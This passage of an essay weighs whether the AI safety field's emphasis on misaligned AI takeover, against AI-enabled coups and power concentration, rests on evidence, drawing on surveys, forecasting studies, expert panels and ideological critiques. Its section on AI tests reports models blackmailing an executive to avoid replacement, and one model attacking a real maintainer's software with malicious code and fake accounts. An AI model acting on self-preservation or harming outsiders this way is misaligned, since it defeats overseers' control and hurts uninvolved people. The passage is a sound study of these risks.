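Davidson and his co-authors called coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, and said that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, the problem would still be worth working on because it is so neglected. One commenter thought this reasoning could backfire. Suppose a misaligned takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy 10% of it. If AI takeover has a 30% chance of happening and a successful coup would remove that risk, the coup would reduce the expected loss from 30% to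 10% of the future's value.

A reply pointed out that coups are most likely to succeed when AI is obedient. Someone who uses AI to seize a country can't easily supervise it with human staff, since most of them would oppose the coup. If the AI hands him power without that supervision, alignment was probably going well. If the chance of AI takeover in such a case would otherwise have been only 5%, the coup increases the expected loss from 5% to 10%. However, the AI might be misaligned and find the new ruler useful for a while. A coup in one country also would not necessarily end a race with others.

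Some safeguards, such as alignment audits, help against both dangers and so avoid this trade-off. The report also suggested that warning about coups might persuade governments to slow AI development when warning about misalignment could not. People who mainly fear misaligned takeover therefore have a tactical reason to talk about coups, so growing discussion of coups doesn't show that everyone involved has raised their estimate of the risk.

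Another commenter worried that leaders might respond to warnings about coups by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies or by racing harder against China, which would increase the danger.

80,000 Hours also published its article on AI-enabled power grabs in April 2025, drawing on the same work. By December, Hadshar had expanded it into an article on extreme power concentration, which added two ways this could happen without a coup. A few people might become so rich that governments depended on them for revenue and no longer needed to serve ordinary citizens. And if a few companies controlled the AI systems that advised people, the public might lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it.

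Hadshar acknowledged that the subject was unsettled. She had found surprisingly little analysis of how people might lose the ability to understand events, and she wanted to know which routes to power mattered most. She described her own reasons for thinking power concentration was bad as woolly, a mixture of common sense and dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. Some people thought concentration might be good, either because it was the only way to stop AI takeover or because a dictator might reflect carefully and do the right thing. 80,000 Hours gave the problem such a high priority while there was still little research on it, much as the field had once done with misaligned AI.

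### The February 2026 survey

A survey conducted before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security showed how far opinion had moved. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly. They rated whether each problem should receive fewer or more resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78 on average, the highest of any risk, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Work on making the future better, rather than only avoiding disaster, scored +0.51, while misaligned takeover scored −0.14.

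The −0.14 is equivalent to about eight more people answering "less" than "more", with everyone else happy to leave resources as they were. The question was about changes from the present, when AI safety was probably receiving at least ten times as much effort as human power concentration. The answers therefore don't show that these leaders had stopped worrying about misaligned AI, or which catastrophe they thought most likely.

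Respondents' views on misaligned takeover depended on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. This split is some of the better evidence that respondents were reasoning about the world rather than repeating a popular view, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to worry that nobody will solve alignment in time. It also implies that support for work on misalignment should have grown since February if the faster progress of 2026 led respondents to expect AGI sooner. No one seems to have repeated the survey to check.

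Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest. This shows a change in the kind of work people wanted, but they may still have feared the same danger. For example, one respondent wanted much more work on slowing or pausing AI development, which could help prevent a misaligned takeover as well as a coup.

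William MacAskill ran a separate poll at the summit, which only 16 people answered. He asked them to rank nine areas by priority for a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on people's knowledge and decisions tied for third with how to govern the world after general AI arrives. Biological risk came fifth.

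Unlike the larger survey, this poll stipulated that the person could do any of the work. This ruled out comparative advantage, which might otherwise lead people to recommend alignment research simply because they know many programmers. But the ranking still combines probability with stakes, tractability and neglectedness. MacAskill also warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased by who had filled in the form.

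### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, who studies safety in systems of interacting AI agents and institutions, objected to describing these results as the views of the field's leaders. He thought the organisers had drawn attendees heavily from one set of organisations and offices, which he guessed accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Some of the most prominent people in that group had written memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers had put these memos on the reading list and then asked attendees what to prioritise, which Kulveit said had produced an echo chamber.

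He also found the question ambiguous. Some respondents might have assumed a fixed budget, so more for one problem meant less for another. Others might have wanted every problem to receive more. Only the first group would need to vote against anything, so the negative score for misaligned takeover might partly depend on how respondents read the question.

One organiser accepted that the organisers had selected people concerned with existential risk, and that some had taken the survey after reading the agenda and memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did well in those votes, while some of the highlighted memos did not. The organiser thought many people had already considered these questions, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though there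 was no complete record.

Another commenter listed five groups that he thought had different views from the summit's core, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Pause AI movement and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The first commenter replied that a better test would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group.

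Selection is a serious problem for estimating what the whole field thinks, but less of one for testing lock-in. People from the same circles had long helped to sustain the emphasis on misaligned takeover, so they are a reasonable group in which to look for a change of mind. Priming is harder to dismiss, because it could produce an apparent change that faded after the event. The organisers could compare early answers with late ones if they know when each person answered and when each memo went online. Without that comparison, the survey shows that this group had become willing to prioritise human takeover, but not how firmly its members held that view.

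### Hutchinson's reasons and causes

In a May 2026 essay, Michelle Hutchinson tried to separate good reasons for this shift from factors that might have caused it without justifying it. She was writing specifically about the move away from focusing on human extinction among longtermists, people who give great weight to the very long-run future. She found three changes in the world that might justify some of that move.

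One was that alignment looked more promising. It had once seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all, but current models can work out what people want from a short, vague request. When models misbehave, the reason is often easy to understand, as when they cheat to complete a task. But an AI can understand people's goals without sharing them, and attendees at the February summit disagreed about how well alignment was going. Hutchinson also said that more people now worked on alignment, so an additional researcher might achieve less. This is a reason to change priorities even if the danger is as great as ever.

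Her second reason was that AI progress had been continuous and moderately fast. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize power with it, and if it took decades, governments could adapt. At an intermediate speed, ambitious people would have time to plan, but institutions might not have time to stop them. This is a more specific reason to expect coups than the general observation that slower progress leaves more time for human conflict.

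The third was the state of American government. Hutchinson thought the federal government was unusually opposed to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected it to be when AI reached this stage. Weaker checks make it easier for a president or a company leader to gain too much power.

She then listed worse reasons why people's views might have changed. The upheaval on OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of AI leaders vivid, even to people who had already allowed for them in theory. American politics had become more divided, which made defending democracy feel urgent. And as AI safety became mainstream, the field had gained allies who found power concentration easier to believe in than extinction. That gave people a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise power concentration. One commenter thought this last factor might explain the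 whole shift.

It is hard to assign any event to only one of these lists. The failure of OpenAI's board was vivid, but it also gave new information about how well that kind of oversight works. It could reasonably lead someone to raise their estimate a little, though a person who thought about it every day might raise it too much.

Some of the relevant arguments were old. Hutchinson recalled that in the late 2010s Ben Garfinkel had discussed the possibility that the gap in value between ordinary survival and the best possible future might be much larger than the gap between extinction and ordinary survival. If so, humanity could survive under a bad government and still lose most of the future's potential value. Hutchinson reasoned that people who already knew this argument should change their minds less than people who had learned something new about alignment.

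She also had a longtermist reason to resist the shift. The effects of most human actions fade over centuries, but extinction is permanent. A dictatorship might end when the dictator dies, unless AI makes him immortal. A commenter replied that preventing extinction this decade has a huge long-run effect only if the risk later falls and stays low. People who expect that usually think humanity will spread through space, and the same expansion might make a government or set of values permanent.

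MacAskill questioned how much AI safety had to do with extinction. He thought that if AI took power, humans would probably still survive beyond 2100 and AI would almost certainly spread to the stars. He saw a less than 1% chance that an event this century would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. On this view, misaligned takeover and human power concentration are both disputes over who will guide the future. Others found his confidence in human survival surprising. Someone who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone has a stronger reason to keep the two dangers apart.

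### What moved and what stayed

The timing fits the evidence explanation fairly well, since people in 2020 could not have known how well language models would understand instructions or how American government would look in 2026. But fashion could also explain the shift, because a few well-connected people did much of the work. Davidson and MacAskill both work at Forethought, and Hadshar co-wrote both the coups report and the 80,000 Hours article. When a small group produces the main report on a subject and its best-known introduction, and one of its members runs a poll on it, others may agree with the group before they have studied the subject.

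Strict lock-in, the idea that the community could not question its original emphasis, is the weakest explanation. The people who raised the profile of power concentration belonged to the founding community, and they persuaded its careers organisation to list the problem among the world's most pressing. Scholars of coups and authoritarian government have had a surprisingly small part in the shift, given how much they know about how rulers lose the support of armies and officials.

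Budgets changed less than opinion, though they showed some signs of movement. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered funding, advice and help setting up projects, even to people without an obvious background or a concrete idea. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who considered power concentration at least as great a risk as AI takeover, invited people with plans in the area to apply for money to change careers. The grantmaker hoped ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027, and warned that the first 50 would find it hard. The lag could be a sign of lock-in, but a careful funder might also move this slowly in the first two years of a field with few proposals.

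Much of the founding theory also carried over. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to introduce power concentration, a company builds AI that can do AI research, and the resulting intelligence explosion gives the company enormous influence. Davidson likewise argued that automating AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. In both accounts, AI improves itself and whoever controls it may gain decisive power. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described much the same process, but they expected the winner to lose control of the AI.

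Some parts of the new concern don't depend on this. An army of obedient robots would be dangerous even if several companies could build equally good ones, and governments could stop depending on their citizens' work even without explosive growth in AI ability. Secret loyalties would be harder to hide, though, if rivals and inspectors had AI as capable as the systems they were checking, and exclusive access would matter much less if competitors soon caught up. Caplan, who doubted that any country could hold on to a breakthrough, came to fear instead that countries might gradually and peacefully merge into a totalitarian world government.

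So the founding theory may have shaped which human dangers the community found easiest to take seriously. A coup by the leader of a runaway AI project fits that theory much better than the failures Critch described, which have no single culprit. The premise of an intelligence explosion could still be right, and the acceleration in AI progress during 2026 has made it more plausible. But someone who thinks such an explosion is unlikely should lower their estimates of both misaligned takeover and AI-enabled coups. Both dangers could then become less important relative to wars, biological attacks and slower kinds of political decay, even if the ratio between them stayed the same.

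## Support for takeover risk from outside the founding community

If the emphasis on misaligned takeover reflects how likely it is, informed people who were not influenced by Yudkowsky or Bostrom should reach a similar view. They would have to accept both that misaligned AI is a serious danger and that it is a larger one than humans who misuse AI or seize power with it. Most of the evidence from outside the safety community is relevant only to the first claim.

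People the founders haven't influenced are also hard to find. A survey of ordinary researchers may still use questions written by a member of the safety community, and a scientist who changes his mind because of new evidence may have first heard the argument from Bostrom years earlier.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 each to answer questions about the future. About 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers on the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

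| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The top row covers every catastrophe in the second row, plus any that people cause with AI they control. Its figures should therefore be at least as high, but they are lower. Dividing the second row's mean by the top row's would make loss of control about 120% of the total risk.

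Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, explains part of the gap between the two medians. People prefer round numbers and hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents say 10% or more. On the first question 47% did, and on the second 51%. The second question may also have made disaster easier to imagine by naming a way for it to happen. We can't tell from these answers how researchers divide the risk among causes, but they do show that a typical AI researcher considers the danger real, though much smaller than the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 did. The leaders' median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

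Another question comes closer to a comparison. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations, 73% said "substantial" or "extreme". The figure was the same for dangerous groups that use AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Neither of the two scenarios about misaligned goals was among the top five, the lowest of which had 71%. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme":

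| Scenario | Rank out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian rulers control their populations with AI | 3rd |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools with AI | 5th |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 7th |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | 10th |

Mainstream researchers appear to reverse the safety community's order. Their ranking is evidence that they don't share the emphasis on takeover, but weak evidence about which permanent catastrophe they think most likely. Deepfakes came first, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about the AI of the day. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it. A scenario could also score highly because it was likely or because it was terrible, and it could include temporary harms, such as a ruler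 who watches his citizens with AI for ten years and then falls.

After reading a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

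The survey's respondents were fairly independent of the founding community. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who did theirs in North America and Europe, where the safety community has its main centres. The people who wrote the questions were less independent, since Katja Grace, who led the survey, had run the LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy funded it.

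Critics objected to the AI Impacts survey when its results came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She suspected that people who reply to emailed survey invitations are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard.

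In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responded to the worry that the survey's respondents were unrepresentative. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% said the effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Seniority also made little difference. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that 56% of researchers with over 10,000 citations gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

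These are good answers to the charge that worried people dominated the survey, but they do less to answer Dietterich, because wording clearly affected the results. Researchers gave even odds that AI could do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but gave the same odds of it being able to automate every *occupation* only by 2116. The forecasts were also unstable, since a similar group surveyed a year earlier had put the first date at 2060. The 5% median is best understood as a widely shared, rough impression that the danger is not negligible.

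Other surveys of researchers fit that description. The journal version cites a 2019 survey in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% of whom agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. But answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, asked before the start of a public event at Harvard where people had chosen to come and hear about AI risk.

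### Forecasters who tried to persuade one another

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists on various catastrophes and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to change one another's minds through argument, and those who succeeded earned money.

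The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Although they disagreed about the size of the risk, both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or an engineered disease.

That agreement supports a focus on AI, but not specifically on misaligned AI, because the question covered extinction by any route, including a war fought with AI weapons. It also left out permanent dictatorship and takeovers that most people survive.

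In a follow-up study, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people from the two extremes for about eight weeks, but few changed their minds. The worried group still gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. By the end, the two sides understood each other's arguments, and most of their disagreement came from broader views about how fast the world changes and how well people respond to danger. If the arguments for takeover were as strong as believers think, one might expect them to have persuaded more of the sceptics, though the sceptics' arguments did not persuade the believers either.

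The experts were also less independent than the name suggests. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) reports that the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert when he was not one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that forecasting as a hobby overlaps heavily with effective altruism. This is the selection effect described in the earlier model of who joins the field, and it may apply to both the experts and the forecasters.

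Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that nobody can know these probabilities. An insurer can look at past accidents and an astronomer can calculate the paths of asteroids, but human extinction from AI has no precedent and no reliable theory to predict it. A superforecaster's good record on questions such as elections can't show whether her estimate of a rare disaster is far too high. To explain why, they imagine two forecasters. One gives the true probability of every event, and the other gives the same answers except that she never goes below 1%. A common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to reliably tell them apart. The wording of a question can matter even more than the forecaster. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked.

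Someone who accepts this should also distrust the superforecasters' low figure. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not predict whether a person's estimate of extinction risk was high or low, so the check gives no reason to side with either group on extinction. AI Impacts replies more generally that any decision to hurry or regulate AI already depends on somebody's guess, and it helps to know what informed people guess.

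This kind of uncertainty is greater for some causes than for others. A forecaster estimating the chance of a coup can start from hundreds of past coups, though those happened in a world where soldiers could refuse to obey. There is no comparable record for AI takeover, which makes estimates of it less reliable but is not a reason to raise or lower them.

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts. Its report on the panel's early results gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress, but the panellists had predicted that 23% of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report in November 2025 after a reader's complaint, which is recorded under *Introducing LEAP*.

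### The MIT panel

The panel of 272 experts assembled by Saeri, Graham and colleagues is the most useful successor to these studies, because its members estimated the risks from misalignment, power centralisation and misuse separately. They estimated each risk twice, once assuming that nobody takes further precautions and once assuming that companies and governments make practical, affordable efforts to reduce it.

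| Risk of catastrophe by 2030 | No further precautions | With practical precautions | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |

On average, the experts expected precautions to remove nearly half of the risk from misalignment and slightly less of the risk from power centralisation. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are the best placed to profit from it. If this is right, work on misalignment may achieve more for the same effort. That would be a reason to emphasise misalignment even though it comes last in both columns. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading much into such gaps, since panellists may have imagined different precautions.

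Panellists rated only risks in their own areas, so each row comes from different people. The figure for misalignment comes from people who study it and may think it unusually serious. On one question, all panellists could choose from the full list of 24 risks, naming the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27% and power centralisation second with 24%, while misalignment was not in the top five. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

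This panel has weaker ties to the founding community than the other studies do. An Australian bank paid for the research, the list of risks came from 74 earlier frameworks, and the panel members worked in 37 countries. But the team recruited many members through referrals and a self-nomination form, and some members were well-known AI safety researchers.

A defender of the emphasis on takeover could reply that the panel was answering a different question. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines power centralisation so broadly that it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Five years is also a short time for an AI to gain lasting control over the world, but long enough for a cyberattack to cost $100 billion. However, the definition of misalignment is also broad enough to include failures far short of takeover, since it covers any AI that acts against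 the goals of its designers or users. Narrowing both definitions would lower both figures, and we can't tell from the panel's answers which would fall further. Still, experts from a wide range of backgrounds had the chance to single out misalignment and did not.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did as much as anyone to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Neither came from the safety community, and in 2023 both began to warn that humans might lose control of AI.

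Hinton had heard the argument before. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, describes the two men talking at a meeting in London. At the time, Hinton did not expect AI of the kind Bostrom feared before 2070. He was pessimistic anyway, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He gave two main reasons. First, language models contained far more knowledge than any person has, despite having only about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Second, thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do. Bostrom had also written about how easily digital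 minds could be copied, but Hinton came to appreciate this second advantage through his own research, while trying to design low-power computers that worked more like brains.

Bengio changed his mind after using ChatGPT and seeing its successor, GPT-4. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but by mid-2023 he thought it would probably take between five and 20 years. He too had come across the safety community's arguments years earlier without acting on them.

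Both men's concern is good evidence that the danger is real. They understood the technology, had ignored the arguments when the evidence was weaker, and had little to gain from deciding that their life's work might be a disaster. But they changed their minds because they came to expect more capable AI, sooner. A machine that learns better than a brain would be dangerous if it had its own goals, and also if it obeyed a dictator. Their reasons therefore support higher estimates of both misaligned takeover and power concentration, but are little help in judging which risk is larger.

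Neither has published a breakdown of the risk. In December 2024 Hinton gave AI a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In his Nobel banquet speech that month, he first listed authoritarian surveillance, cybercrime, new viruses and autonomous weapons, which he said needed urgent attention, and then the longer-term threat of losing control to digital beings smarter than ourselves. This order reflects when he expected each danger, not how likely he thought it was. He has since come to expect loss of control sooner. At the November 2026 lectures where Christiano gave his warning, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than people had thought and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

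In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio describes two separate problems that both need a solution. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its makers intend, and that even if someone did, the world lacks institutions to stop the people in charge of it from abusing their power. His position is closer to that of people who now warn about AI-enabled coups than to that of the founding texts.

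LeCun shared the same prize and knows the same technology, but he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They said that evolution gave this desire to some social animals and that engineers have no reason to give it to machines. Two converts are also a poor sample, because famous people who change their minds get far more attention than those who don't. The conversions do show that people other than Yudkowsky's readers can come to fear misaligned AI. The AI Impacts survey is a better guide to how many researchers share that fear.

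### What AI systems do in tests

AI systems' behaviour should be the most independent evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Rose Hadshar, who later co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, reviewed the evidence for misaligned power-seeking in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and called it "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way its developers did not want, but found it unclear whether this would ever become extreme enough to threaten humanity.

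Researchers have since observed more deliberate misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where each could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and two other models did so in 80%. The models hardly ever did this when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal, so the blackmail was a response to the situation rather than random bad behaviour.

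In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, according to its October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

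Its researchers then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm without acting on that knowledge, as people who fear misalignment had long predicted. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

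These results make it very hard to argue that misalignment is only a theoretical worry, but they are much less informative about takeover. When a model attacks a stranger's software while pursuing a task people gave it, that does not show that it would seek lasting power or could gain it.

The results are even weaker evidence about takeover's share of the total risk. Suppose a forecaster puts misaligned takeover and AI-enabled dictatorship at 10% each, then raises takeover to 15% because of these tests. Takeover's share of the two rises from 50% to 60%. But she might also reason that companies that can't predict how their models will treat strangers would struggle to notice that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that a model willing to attack innocent people would be useful to a dictator. If she therefore raises dictatorship to 13%, takeover's share is only 54%.

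Experiments can also make a danger easier to see without making it larger. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves when given the chance, but they can't measure this for a president or the head of an AI company. A field that relied mainly on such measurements would worry more and more about AI systems, even if the danger from powerful people were growing just as fast.

Some of the criticism of these tests comes from within the institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find something, relied on striking anecdotes and described what they saw in human terms, and much of what they reported did not survive stricter tests. Among the AI tests, the blackmail scenario makes using the affair an obvious way for a model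 to avoid replacement and leaves it few others. Models have also been trained on many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and very likely on the founding texts as well. Some of their behaviour may be imitation, in which case it is not fully independent of the founding community.

Better experiments have answered some of these objections. Lynch and colleagues included a comparison without the temptation, and the institute changed one detail at a time when it replayed its incident, as Summerfield and his colleagues had asked researchers to do. Nobody had designed that exercise to provoke an attack on an outsider. The point about imitation matters for understanding what is going on inside the model, but an AI that attacked someone's software or seized power because it was copying a story would still have done harm.

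## Critics who trace the focus to ideology

Some critics think misaligned takeover became prominent because of what people in the field value, who they are and who pays them. They make four charges that people often treat as one. Each charge needs different evidence, and not all of them are relevant to how likely takeover is.

| Charge | What would support it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| *Historical descent*: the concern comes from eugenics | Links between eugenicists and today's AI thinkers, and signs that the old ideas still affect their judgements | Mainly who should decide |
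| *Moral assumptions*: the concern depends on unusual values | Priorities that change when people drop those values | How bad takeover would be compared with other harms |
| *Social narrowness*: a small, similar group defined the danger | Different priorities among equally informed people from elsewhere | Who should decide, and the probability if the group shares a mistake |
| *Commercial interest*: the concern suits AI companies | Emphasis that follows the companies' interests | Who should decide, and how far to trust what companies say |

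Most of these critics compare fear of superintelligence with the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and badly paid work. They say much less about whether misaligned AI is more dangerous than a dictator with obedient AI.

### From eugenics to longtermism

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, their answer is that the values motivating much of this work come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they consider a single bundle of overlapping movements.

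They used three kinds of source, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper. They read what leading figures in the movement had written, followed journalists' investigations of its projects and finances, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The lineage has roughly five steps, most of which Torres explained at a public event (Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*):

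1. After Darwin, Francis Galton and other eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
2. Some twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to go further and create a superior species to succeed humanity. The biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.
3. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to change people within one generation instead of over many. Modern transhumanism emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the Extropians were its first organised movement.
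4. Some transhumanists saw AI as another way to create posthuman beings. One of them, Ben Goertzel, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 2007 book.
5. Bostrom, who had taken part in the Extropian movement, defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later added utilitarian ones. His work became a foundation of longtermism.

The individual links are fairly well documented, but people disagree about their significance. Torres calls transhumanism a "liberal" eugenics, in which people freely choose their own enhancements. Transhumanists think the old eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, while Torres expects the liberal version to restrict freedom in practice. Bostrom had listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, among the existential risks. In 2023 he apologised for racist posts he had written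 in the 1990s. Asked whether he supported eugenics, he wrote, "No, not as the term is commonly understood", according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices are still widespread. They point to the movement's preoccupation with IQ and to longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, whom they consider a scientific racist. This is evidence about these people's attitudes, and a reason not to let them choose humanity's future for everyone. Showing that those attitudes affect forecasts of AI takeover would require finding a step in the forecasts that depends on them. Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Contributors to that issue reviewed one another's work, so the paper's reviewers may not have included its strongest critics.

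Torres's own account shows why ideological ancestry explains so little about how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Torres divides the movement into "doomers", such as Yudkowsky, and accelerationists, who want to build AI faster. Both groups hope for digital minds, immortality and the settlement of space, and Torres says they differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. Their shared ancestry can't explain that difference. Yudkowsky moved from the second group to the first without giving up the hopes that Torres attributes to both. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It may help to explain why both groups find superintelligence so important, but it can't settle which of them is right about the danger.

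Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of their historical claims, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems with well-defined uses, which engineers can test. If they are right about testing, companies that build general-purpose systems anyway are more likely to release AI that behaves in ways nobody intended, which is much of what the safety community fears.

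### How much depends on valuing the far future

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside it. When Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, accused it of relying on a "techno-utopian approach", she worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and he worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. They identified three beliefs behind the approach:

- *Transhumanism*, here the belief that enhanced or digital successors could live much better lives than ours.
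- *Total utilitarianism*, which requires people to maximise the total amount of wellbeing, including by bringing more happy beings into existence.
- *Strong longtermism*, the belief that in at least some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would then be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They doubt many people would put the two in the same category.

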